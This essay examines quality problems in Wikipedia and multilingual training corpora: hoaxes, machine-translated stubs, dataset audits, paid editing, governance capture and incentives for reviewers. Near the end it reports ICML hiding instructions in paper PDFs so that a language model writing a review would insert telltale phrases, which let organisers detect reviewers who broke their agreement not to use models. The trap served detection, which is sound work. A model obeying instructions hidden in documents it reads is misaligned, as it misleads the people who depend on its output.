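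Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed on 12 September 2025 to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a repost of the decision, gives the reasons. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and many contained nonsense from machine translation. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to keep finding and deleting it.

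The Greenlandic and Scots Wikipedias each depended heavily on one very active administrator, but the Greenlandic one was a specialist who removed nonsense and the Scots one was a teenager who wrote it. A dataset builder could not have detected this difference by counting administrators. A fluent speaker of each language probably could have by reading twenty pages of that edition.

### Machine translation in small editions

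DW's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) describes a loop in which language models train heavily on Wikipedia, and machine-written text and translations then end up in its smaller editions. Some commenters called the Greenlandic case a "doom spiral".

There is evidence for separate parts of this loop. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles in many languages for signs that a bot or Wikipedia's own translation tool had produced them. It found such signs in 13 percent of articles overall, 15 percent in Hindi and 41.5 percent in Swahili (44 of 106), while most European editions were at 7 percent or less. A person may have carefully corrected a translation, so these figures aren't error rates. The check also misses text that somebody translated elsewhere and pasted in.

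*Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) cites earlier work by the same team, in which models trained on bot-made or template-translated articles did worse than models trained on articles written by people. Mistranslations could plausibly pass from a model into Wikipedia and then into another model, but neither study traced one through that loop, so the size of the effect is unknown.

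### What audits of multilingual text found

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 language-specific collections from five large datasets. The volunteers read about 100 random lines from each collection and marked those that were in the wrong language, were not language at all or, in translation datasets, had the wrong translation. Fifteen of the collections had no correct lines.

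| Dataset | Languages checked | Correct lines, average language | Correct lines, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% |

The last column gives large languages more weight, which hides problems in small ones. By that measure, 7 percent of mC4 was bad, but the average language had 28 percent. The team deliberately included the smallest languages, so neither column describes a whole dataset.

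A line marked "correct" in this audit could still be factually false. Checking 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours, and people who didn't speak the language could often do it with a dictionary and a search engine.

Later audits suggest that data for the smallest languages is still poor. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a web corpus covering 1,868 language-script pairs. In about a third of the languages, more than 10 percent of documents contained none of the words that distinguish the language from others, so the team filtered those languages again. In 70 percent of the final collections, over half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. For these languages, the corpus may contain almost nothing to counter an error in the local Wikipedia.

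Native speakers can find unusable text in datasets for languages such as Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) checked 100 examples from each of several datasets. Only 12 percent of the Lombard sample from HPLT 3.0, a web corpus released in late 2025, was usable. Much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Ladin. In the CulturaX sample, 93 percent was boilerplate, nearly all of it from bot-made Wikipedia stubs about towns and stations.

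Individual judgement affects the results of small audits. Kreutzer and colleagues found 12 percent of the English–Lombard part of WikiMatrix usable, while Signoroni and Rychlý found 25 percent usable. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large between two samples of 100, so a builder should have two people read some of the same lines.

Wikipedia fares poorly under the cleaning that builders apply to other websites. Tatariya and colleagues ran standard cleaning on every edition except English and removed 29 percent of all articles, mostly near-copies. The Cebuano edition, which is almost entirely bot-made, lost 80 percent of its 6.1 million articles. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60 percent, including many pages whose entire text was the word for "Reference". However, 113 of the editions in the least-resourced languages were in the best of the study's four quality tiers, so small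 size alone is not a good reason to reject an edition.

Mid-sized languages have different problems. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) examined the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. An AI agent searched for systematic defects and wrote a simple test for each, for under $3 a run. A native speaker then judged sample documents without knowing which test had selected them. The largest defect was a machine-generated content farm that made up 5.3 percent of the documents and 12.3 percent of the words. In a random control sample, only 2 of 25 documents were defective.

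The speaker labelled 255 documents, and the labels supported six of the agent's seven findings. For the seventh, only 1 of 14 labelled documents was defective, so the team released that test as an unconfirmed candidate. The tests can check the whole Slovak corpus in under a second, and people can reuse them on later crawls. The agent may be unnecessary, because showing the same model 300 documents that the language identifier was unsure about produced more confirmed tests than any agent run, at less than half the cost.

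*HPLT 3.0* (2025) calls assessing the quality of trillions of tokens in hundreds of languages "an impossible proposition", but reviewers can read samples. Reading 100 lines from each of FineWeb2's 1,868 collections, at two hours each, would take about 3,700 hours, or a year's work for two people. Reviewers would find gibberish, text in the wrong language and templates, but few hoaxes.

### Measuring the gaps

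The number of articles per active editor can be a badly misleading measure of coverage. The Czech Wikipedia has 598,676 articles and 4,016 active users, or 149 articles per user. The Zulu edition has 12,732 articles and 120 active users, or 106 per user, so it appears better covered.

Wikipedia counts people as active if they have done anything on the site in the past 30 days, even just fixing a link. The ratio also doesn't show how few people could check any one subject. If one editor in 200 could check a medical article, the Czech edition would have 20 such people and the Zulu edition probably none. A builder should instead count the people who changed prose at least five times in the past year, leave out bots, and report the total as well as the ratio. A builder should also calculate the share of pages that the most prolific author wrote, because this would have alerted people to the problem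 in the Scots edition years earlier.

The share of pages without sources is easy to measure but unfair to small languages. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) notes that editors in these languages struggle partly because little suitable source material exists in them. Builders should therefore accept sources in other languages and record separately whether a reviewer could read them.

The share of pages with a quality rating shows how much of a Wikipedia edition someone has looked at, provided the ratings came from people other than the author. According to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022), almost all Wikipedia training sets include every article regardless of quality. A program could supply missing ratings. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Wikipedia Articles for Content Quality Assessment across Languages* (2024) describes one designed for any edition but tests it only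 on English and French.

Builders who can't read a language can still measure repetition. Across the Wikipedia editions that Tatariya and colleagues studied, the share of near-copies correlated at 0.63 with an independent estimate of the share of bot-made articles. Depth+, a formula that combines editor activity, edits and the ratio of articles to other pages, is less useful because about half of all editions score below 0.3, while the Cree edition, with 187 articles, ranks near the top.

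To count qualified reviewers, a builder has to list them by name. For each subject in each language, the builder can list the people who know the subject, can read the language and its sources, and have agreed to help. Many of these lists will be empty, and the builder should publish those counts as zeros. If the Zulu data were simply labeled "reviewed", users would not know that reviewers had read the football pages but nobody had read the medical ones.

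### Subjects that few people can check

Even in English, many subjects have almost no reviewers. Badhe and colleagues list rare diseases, local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts among the subjects models handle poorly. They also point to regions whose historical records reached the web late or only in part.

Local history is hard to check by searching because the evidence is often on paper. A search for an older source will fail for a real chapel as well as an invented one. An archivist in the right town may be able to check twenty pages in an afternoon, so it makes sense to group pages by place before looking for a reviewer.

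The people who know most about the subject of a minor biography are often the subject, family and former colleagues, who all have an interest in what it says. They can still point to records that others can check. Wikipedia's coverage of people is also uneven. DW reports that only 10 to 20 percent of its editors are women and that entire categories of notable women are missing. Volunteers have been filling this gap since 2015 through the Women in Red project. A neglected scientist will often have no mention on Wikipedia before a biography is added, but the lack of earlier mentions is also a sign of a hoax.

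Oral and practical knowledge may not be documented anywhere. Aeon's *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge* argues that widely used models marginalise oral traditions and embodied practice. A dataset builder could accept a recording that identifies the speaker, place and date, and ask a second speaker from another family whether they know the same story. This would show that people tell the story, but not that its events happened. For a craft technique, the best check may be to have another practitioner try it.

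In very small fields, the experts are not independent. Suppose eight people can read a certain script. One wrote the page and four have published with the author, which leaves three possible reviewers, two of whom may belong to a rival school. Whether the page is accepted could then depend on whom the builder asks. It helps to ask narrow questions, such as whether the cited inscription exists, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether other specialists read it differently. People who disagree about what an inscription means can often agree on those answers. If they confirm a dispute, the corpus should contain both accounts.

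Reviewers can even disagree about what counts as correct writing. Lombard has no agreed spelling, and Signoroni and Rychlý list nine competing systems. A reviewer used to the Milanese system could mark correct Brescian as wrong. OLDI Seed, a carefully curated dataset, was 99 to 100 percent correct in their samples but contained no text in eastern spelling, a gap that an audit of accuracy alone would have missed.

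### What a strict filter deletes

Deleting everything that nobody can check would remove many of these pages. The 2016 hoax data show the same problem with a filter based on appearance. Plain text made up 80 percent of the words in the median successful hoax and 91 percent in the median real article that editors had wrongly flagged. Deleting every page with at least 80 percent plain text would therefore have removed half of the successful hoaxes and more than half of the wrongly flagged real articles.

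Kumar and colleagues warn that wrongly deleting an article may also discourage its author from contributing again. A corpus builder's filter doesn't have that effect, since the page stays online, but the corpus loses the text. The 960 wrongly flagged articles include only those that editors later cleared. Nobody knows how many articles on real subjects editors deleted as hoaxes.

Whether to delete a group of pages depends on what share of them is bad (q), the harm from keeping one bad page (H) and the value of keeping one good page (V). Deleting the whole group is worthwhile if qH is greater than (1 − q)V, or

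H/V > (1 − q)/q

The table gives this threshold for several groups. "Bad" means false in the first and last rows, and unusable in the others.

| Group | Share that is bad | Delete if H/V is above |
|---|---|---|
| English articles flagged as hoaxes | 96% | 0.05 |
| Lombard in CulturaX | 93% | 0.08 |
| Lombard in HPLT 3.0 | 88% | 0.14 |
| Slovak content farm | 74% | 0.36 |
| English articles without sources | 0.5% | 194 |

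Even if all of the roughly 200 hoaxes estimated earlier for an English snapshot were among the 39,000 articles tagged as unsourced, as assumed in the last row, deleting those articles would remove 194 real ones for each hoax. Undiscovered hoaxes would lower that number, but there would have to be thousands of them to justify deletion for ordinary subjects. Deletion is easier to defend for medical claims, where one false page may do more harm than hundreds of accurate ones do good.

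A good page is also more valuable when text is scarce. The Lombard part of HPLT 3.0 has 1.6 million entries. If 12 percent are usable, that is about 190,000 entries, while the curated Lombard datasets have between 4,000 and 7,200 each. Deleting the whole collection would then discard far more good Lombard than the curated datasets contain. Signoroni and Rychlý consider the collection arguably unusable as it stands, because no program can yet reliably separate the good entries. A builder could set the collection aside until such a program exists.

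### Deleting, down-weighting, labelling and commissioning

The case for deletion is strongest for templates, content farms and text in the wrong language. Tatariya and colleagues trained small models in 50 languages on raw and cleaned Wikipedia text and tested how well they sorted sentences by topic. Cleaning barely changed most scores and raised the Cebuano score by 12 percent. Models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text did worse on average, so the cleaning had mostly removed the poorer articles.

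Acehnese, a language of Indonesia with about 13,000 articles, was an exception. Cleaning removed 54 percent of them and lowered the score of a model trained from scratch by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team instead adapted an existing multilingual model, cleaning raised the score by 0.08. When a language has so few articles, even repetitive ones may help a model that has nothing else to learn from. None of these tests measured whether the models' statements were true.

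Down-weighting suits text that is probably sound but unchecked, though the method for choosing weights matters. Penedo and colleagues repeated documents up to ten times, depending on how many near-copies the crawl had contained and how often their filters rejected documents with that many copies. In French, documents with no copies were rejected more often than average, so they got the minimum weight of one. The team saw a similar pattern in most languages it checked. Even a good page of local history would get the lowest weight if it existed on only one website. Builders should exempt thinly covered subjects from such a rule.

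Labelling means recording what kind of check each page has had, such as "sources opened", "language checked only" or "no reviewer available". Its main advantage is that a later builder can reverse the decision. Šuppa and colleagues could find several of the Slovak defects only because FineWeb2 publishes detailed information about each document, and Penedo and colleagues also released a pre-filtering version of the corpus. Labels do not protect a model unless the builder acts on them. A warning in the text may not be enough either, since chatbots repeated claims about the invented disease bixonimania even though the preprints said it was made up.

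Commissioning new text is the only option that fills a gap. In the Lombard audit, 72 to 100 percent of the samples from curated datasets were usable, far more than from most web collections. Wiki Education spent roughly $1,100 per article on its programme for scholars, so a thousand articles at that rate would cost about $1.1 million. That is far too much to spend on every missing subject but affordable for a few important ones. The brief has to name the gap precisely. A brief for Lombard should ask for eastern varieties, because a general request would probably bring in more western text.

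The work also needs people who want to do it. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the edition in Nawat, an indigenous language of El Salvador, won official recognition in January 2026 after 16 years as a trial project. It had been dormant for many years until a local group revived it by recruiting and training contributors. The Language Committee cited a seemingly negative attitude towards the Greenlandic Wikipedia as one reason for closing it. A builder who wants text in a small language should first ask its speakers whether they want to supply it, and on what terms.

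## What reviewers and corpus builders gain and lose

Most people who check Wikipedia are volunteers, and others get most of the benefit. When an editor removes a hoax, every later reader and every company that trains on a later snapshot benefits, whether or not they helped. Economists call something like this a public good, and people tend to supply less of it than they collectively want. Corpus builders can pay for checking, but they have to make sure the pay rewards finding errors and not just finishing pages.

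### Volunteers and their readers

Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, very few of whom ever edit. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 estimates about 1.5 billion readers a month and 273,000 editors, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. Nearly 90 percent of visitors have historically come through Google, and the plan describes this traffic as being in "structural decline". According to the Pew Research Center, the foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 percent in a year, and blamed generative AI and search summaries. Bots made more than 88 billion page views in 2025.

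Researchers are less sure that AI is the cause. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with articles that don't. The similar articles lost views relative to the others after ChatGPT's launch. They may also have received fewer edits, especially the newer ones, but that result was inconclusive. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found only a slight drop in views in some scientific categories in late 2024, and left open whether language models contributed to it.

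These results conflict less than they seem to. The first study measures the difference between two groups of articles, so it would miss any loss that affected both equally. The second measures overall traffic, which can change for many reasons. Neither covers the past year and a half, when AI answers became far more common.

Losing readers can discourage editors. Zhang and Zhu found that when the Chinese government blocked the Chinese Wikipedia, contributions from editors overseas, who could still use the site, fell by 42.8 percent. But the block removed a large audience and many fellow editors at once, so it is a poor guide to the effect of an 8 percent decline. People who only wanted one fact, and now get it from a chatbot, may never have been likely to become editors.

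For a corpus builder, the number of experienced editors matters more than page views. According to the foundation's plan, the most active administrators and other trusted editors are not being replaced fast enough. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites research in which language models made it easier for newcomers to start editing while raising the standard expected of them. If the number of newcomers grew while the number of experienced editors fell, fewer people would be able to check a growing amount of text.

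Volunteers can also stop work on purpose. Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might* reports that more than 1,000 editors signed a pledge of solidarity with foundation staff trying to form a union. Some proposed a strike in which prolific editors would fix only the worst vandalism. A builder should avoid taking a snapshot during such a strike for the same reason as during a ClueBot outage.

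The foundation plans to give new editors personal dashboards with suggested tasks and measures of their impact. The best evidence for such a remedy is Gallus's 2016 experiment on the German Wikipedia, where a purely symbolic award raised retention of new editors by 20 percent in the first month and 12 percent in the second. But awards can go to the wrong person, as Zhemao's did, and editors can easily game them if they depend on the number of edits.

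### Companies that use the checking

An AI company benefits from Wikipedia's checking whether or not it pays for it, and so do its competitors. Spending an hour checking every new article would cost about $9.1 million a year. Suppose this were worth $3 million a year to each of five companies. The checking would be worth $15 million in total, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $6.1 million, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

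The foundation does get some money from companies through Wikimedia Enterprise, its commercial data service, which sells access to single articles, hourly snapshots and a live feed of changes. In January 2026, the service named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2026). They joined Google and several smaller firms. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* notes that the financial terms are not public.

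In the year to June 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise had 13 commercial customers and earned $8.3 million, up 148 percent from the year before but only 4 percent of the Wikimedia Foundation's revenue. After costs, it made $3.9 million. At $50 an hour, that would pay for an hour of checking for each of about 77,000 articles, or roughly two fifths of the new articles in a year.

It doesn't pay for any such checks. Customers are buying speed, capacity and guarantees of service, and the surplus helps support the foundation generally. The foundation limits this income to 30 percent of its revenue, so that most of its money keeps coming from small donations. On the 2024–25 figures, the limit would be about $62 million, which leaves plenty of room for larger contracts.

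Copyright law seems unlikely to make companies pay for training text, and the foundation isn't asking for that. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, describes a brief the foundation submitted on 29 October 2026 in the New York litigation against OpenAI. In it, the foundation argues that training on copied text is probably fair use, which needs no permission, but that fetching pages to build a chatbot's answer probably isn't, so the chatbot would have to follow Wikipedia's licence by giving credit and keeping the material under the same terms. The judge had not yet agreed to accept the brief when Rijo wrote.

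Credit in chatbot answers might bring back some readers, but it wouldn't help a page that a model has learned from and doesn't cite. A more direct remedy is for companies to share the cost of checking by paying into a common fund in proportion to how much Wikipedia text they use. Companies could understate their use or steer the money towards subjects with commercial value. The fund would need to publish its priorities and keep companies from choosing individual pages.

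Builders can also help Wikipedia's editors with little effort by reporting false pages they find, which improves the site and the builders' own next snapshot. A person should confirm each problem before reporting it, because sending editors thousands of unchecked flags from a program would leave volunteers to do the builders' checking.

### What persuades experts to help

Academics have little professional reason to correct an encyclopedia, since universities mainly reward publications, grants and teaching. *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with academic economists on what might persuade them to contribute. The working paper (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2020) gives the details.

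The team e-mailed 3,974 economists who had at least five papers in a public research archive, asking each to spend 10 to 20 minutes commenting on Wikipedia articles in their field. The team randomly assigned each economist one of six versions of the e-mail. Half the versions gave only the average readership of a Wikipedia article, 426 views a month, and half added that the chosen articles had at least 1,000. Within each half, a third included no further incentive, a third mentioned that the articles might cite the economist's own research, and a third included both that and a promise of public acknowledgement.

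Those who accepted got links to five or six articles and a simple page for writing comments. A bot then posted the comments for Wikipedia's editors to consider.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Economists invited | 3,974 |
| Opened the first e-mail | 3,346 |
| Agreed to take part | 1,603 |
| Commented on at least one article | 512 |
| Comments posted on Wikipedia | 1,097 |
| Comments that editors had used by December 2019 | 114 |

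In the University of Michigan's *Motivating experts to contribute to open content*, 45 percent of the economists in the baseline group who opened an e-mail asking for help agreed to give it. Mentioning a possible citation raised this to 51 percent, a relative increase of 13 percent. Telling economists about a larger readership or offering them public recognition made no difference to the response rate.

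In the working paper, the increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several effects at once. Its meaning is also unclear, because two explanations would produce the same response to the same sentence. In 2020 the team described a possible citation as a private benefit to the economist, but in the published version they described it as a sign that the article matched the economist's expertise.

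None of the invitation messages significantly changed what economists contributed. Only 13 percent of those invited wrote anything, and editors used about one comment for every 35 invitations. The editors may have lacked time or disagreed with the comments, so the low rate of use may partly reflect a shortage of volunteer editors. A corpus builder could act on experts' comments without waiting for an editor.

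Matching people with the right articles looks more useful than changing the wording of the invitation. Chen and colleagues compared the words in each economist's abstracts with the words in each article using cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same mix of words. In the working paper, comments were about 18 percent longer when the score was one standard deviation higher, and comment quality also rose with the score. This is a correlation, but in an older experiment, Wikipedia editors who got suggestions based on their previous work made nearly four times as many edits as those who got random suggestions.

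The experiment provides little evidence about recruiting reviewers for obscure pages, because the team left out every article with fewer than 1,000 views a month. Reviewers also left less substantial comments on shorter articles. Economists may be unusually willing to help, or this invitation may have been unusually effective. When two members of the team e-mailed 9,532 psychologists in an earlier experiment, only 2 percent agreed to help.

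Matching also creates a conflict of interest. The reviewer whose papers best match a page often has the most to gain from being cited on it. A builder can still use that reviewer, but someone else should decide whether to add the reviewer's own work or remove a rival's.

Naming reviewers publicly takes little effort and lets outsiders see who approved a page. The economists' experiment gives little reason to expect that it will attract more reviewers. The 2020 version listed public acknowledgement among the best predictors of comment quality, but the published abstract reports no significant effect. People can also sign reviews they barely did to get the credit, so the record should include what the reviewer opened and found.

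### Paid contributors and their clients

Some people pay to have Wikipedia changed in their favour. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism began investigating after noticing suspicious edits, and in 2026 it accused Portland Communications, a London public-relations firm, of using paid subcontractors to improve its clients' pages. Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* summarises the allegations, which include burying references to critical reporting on Qatar before the 2022 World Cup and removing evidence that AGRA, a farming project funded by the Gates Foundation, had failed. According to The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026), Wikipedia restored AGRA's page after the Bureau published its findings.

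Edits like these can get past most of the checks described so far. If someone deletes a paragraph of criticism, every remaining sentence may be true and every reference may support its claim. A builder can look for such deletions by comparing revisions and listing well-sourced passages that were removed. Many of these removals will be ordinary tidying, so a reviewer should start with pages about companies, governments and wealthy people.

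Wikipedia's terms of use require paid editors to disclose who is paying them, but a firm can hide the payment by hiring a subcontractor who uses accounts with no visible link to the client. A corpus builder who commissions text can write the same requirement into contracts, including for subcontractors, and refuse to pay when someone breaks it. The builder can't use these contracts to control people paid by someone else.

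Payment can also cause trouble when nobody means to mislead, as it did at the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), whose paid translators use language models. 404 Media reports that Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and unsourced additions. One draft about a French noble family cited a book page that did not mention the family.

OKA's job advertisement expected translators to publish 5 to 20 articles a week in up to 40 hours of work. That allows two to eight hours per article, and the advertised monthly pay works out to roughly $5 to $18 per article. Wiki Education's staff took between 2.7 and 5.4 hours to check one article fully, so a translator publishing 20 articles a week would not have had time to check each one that way.

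OKA's president, Jonathan Zimmermann, replied that translators earn an hourly wage, have no fixed quota and must check their text against the cited sources. He accepted that errors occur, but said some of the worst came from people who produced an unusual amount for the hours they worked, out of enthusiasm rather than pressure from OKA. Output per hour would therefore be an easy warning sign for a builder to monitor, though contributors could learn to avoid detection by overstating their hours.

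OKA has since added a second language model, which compares each finished translation with the original. Zimmermann described the early results as highly effective but gave no figures. This check could catch a sentence that the first model invented, but not an error in the original article, and both models may overlook the same mistake.

Zimmermann would prefer Wikipedia's blocking rule for OKA's translators to apply to everyone. He has a point, because a rule that applies only to openly organised groups gives other groups a reason to stay hidden. A corpus builder can avoid this by sampling all prolific contributors in the same way and treating disclosure as a reason to be lenient about a first honest mistake.

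### When the reviewers are the problem

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. They blocked editors who objected and reverted their changes. Between 2017 and 2020, the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's wartime fascist regime, described the camp as a "collection and labor camp" and gave denialists' low estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' figures.

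The Serbian Wikipedia started in the same month as the Croatian edition and faced similar nationalist pressure, but nobody took it over. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed 15 people to find out why. They concluded that three conditions together had made the Croatian edition vulnerable. It had a large audience that cared about national history, its early leaders let few others into positions of power, and it relied on personal relationships more than formal rules.

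The two editions differed most clearly on the second condition. A founder of the Serbian edition described giving administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and the power to appoint administrators to anyone who stayed for two. On the Croatian edition, one person was for a time practically the only active editor who could appoint administrators. Another leader coordinated decisions in private chats and installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", who can see technical data that reveals when one person is using several accounts. According to one interviewee, one of the two checkusers later fabricated such data.

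This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing two cases whose outcomes were already known. The interviews can't show whether opening up the Croatian edition would have saved it. The Croatian edition averaged 181 active editors a month from 2016, compared with 318 on the Serbian edition, but by then the capture had been going on for years and had probably driven editors away.

Capture is worse than neglect for a corpus builder because it reverses the usual signs of quality. Text that administrators protect stays in place for years, so a rule that favours stable revisions would favour the propaganda. Corrections get reverted, so a program trained on reverts would learn to reject corrections. Even a long hold period would not have helped, since the group was in power for most of a decade.

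Comparison with outside sources would have helped. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias all called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp, and by 2018 several Croatian historians had told a news site that they did not consider the Croatian edition reliable. A corpus builder can pick a few disputed subjects in each language, compare the local articles with other editions, and consult historians who don't edit the site. A difference between editions doesn't show which one is wrong, but one like this deserves a careful look before the builder uses the snapshot.

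A builder who sets up a review panel could rotate its members and open its positions to newcomers. The Serbian case offers some support for openness, but the study did not test rotation. But friends can take turns in a post, and an organised group could easily have its members edit for a month to become administrators. A panel would be harder to capture if outsiders heard appeals and the builder assigned pages at random among qualified people. In the smallest languages, there may be too few qualified people for any of these measures.

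### Reviewers who use AI

A reviewer can also pass the work to a language model and sign the result. In November 2025, the company behind the Pangram detector reported that 21 percent of about 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, appeared to be entirely machine-written. Machine-learning researchers probably use these tools more than most reviewers do, and a detector can't tell whether someone read the paper carefully before asking a model to write the review.

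At ICML, another such conference, the organisers hid instructions in the papers' PDF files that would lead a language model to include certain phrases in its review. In March 2026 they rejected 497 papers because reviewers linked to those papers had used models after agreeing not to. This method could catch only people who gave a model the file and did not notice the odd phrases in its answer, so others may have broken the rule undetected.

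The main loss for a corpus is the independence of its reviewers' judgments. If two reviewers each catch half of all false pages, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. If both paste the page into the same model, they miss half, so the second review adds nothing. The builder may also have already checked the page with that model.

A total ban on reviewers using language models is hard to enforce and would rule out useful help with searching and translation. It seems better to let reviewers use models, ask them to say how, and require evidence that they opened the sources. A corpus builder can ask for the passage that supports each claim, as Wiki Education does with its contributors. A reviewer could get that passage from a model, which may invent it, but a program can check the quotation against any source that is online. For printed books, a second person has to look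 up a sample of the quotations.

### Paying for errors found

If reviewers earn a fixed fee per page, the quickest way to make money is to approve everything. A builder can discourage this by auditing some of the reviews and cutting the pay of people who missed errors. Suppose that skipping a proper check saves the reviewer time worth c. The builder audits a share a of reviews, a share q of pages contain an error, and a careful check raises the chance of catching it by d. If the reviewer loses an amount B for each missed error that an audit finds, careful work pays when

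a × q × d × B > c

Suppose a reviewer gets $50 a page and can save $40 worth of time by skipping the check. The builder audits 5 percent of pages, and careful work raises the chance of catching an error by 80 percentage points. If one page in a thousand is a hoax, the penalty for missing it, B, would have to exceed 40/(0.05 × 0.001 × 0.8), or $1 million, which no reviewer would accept. Unsupported claims are much more common. Almost every page with ten citations contains one, so B needs to be only slightly above $1,000.

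Planted errors can also make the incentive work for rare problems. If the builder puts a known falsehood in one page out of 20 and always checks whether the reviewer reported it, a × q becomes 0.05, and B falls to $1,000. That is the fee for 20 pages, so the builder could pay in batches of 20 and withhold the whole fee when a reviewer misses a planted error. Careful reviewers will sometimes miss one too, so it would be fairer to recheck the batch before withholding the fee, or to withhold it only after several misses.

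There seems to be no published trial of this scheme with corpus reviewers. ICML's trap, the closest example here, shows that planted material can expose rule-breakers, but not that it improves reviews.

The simplest way for reviewers to beat the scheme is to compare the builder's copy of a Wikipedia page with the live version, which would reveal the planted sentence in seconds. Errors planted in commissioned text that hasn't been published yet would be harder to find this way. Reviewers might also flag everything, so the test set needs pages known to be sound, with some penalty for wrongly rejecting them. That penalty should not apply when a reviewer answers "unable to verify", or reviewers will approve obscure pages to protect their pay.

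Planted errors also raise ethical problems. Putting them in private copies keeps them away from readers, unlike Magnus's test on the live site, but a corpus builder should still tell reviewers beforehand that some pages are tests and explain how the results affect their pay. The builder should be more careful with volunteers, because every test page takes time that they gave for real checking. Volunteers should be able to refuse test pages without losing their place on the project. The builder should also list every planted sentence and search for them all automatically before training begins, since a forgotten error would enter the corpus with a reviewer's approval.
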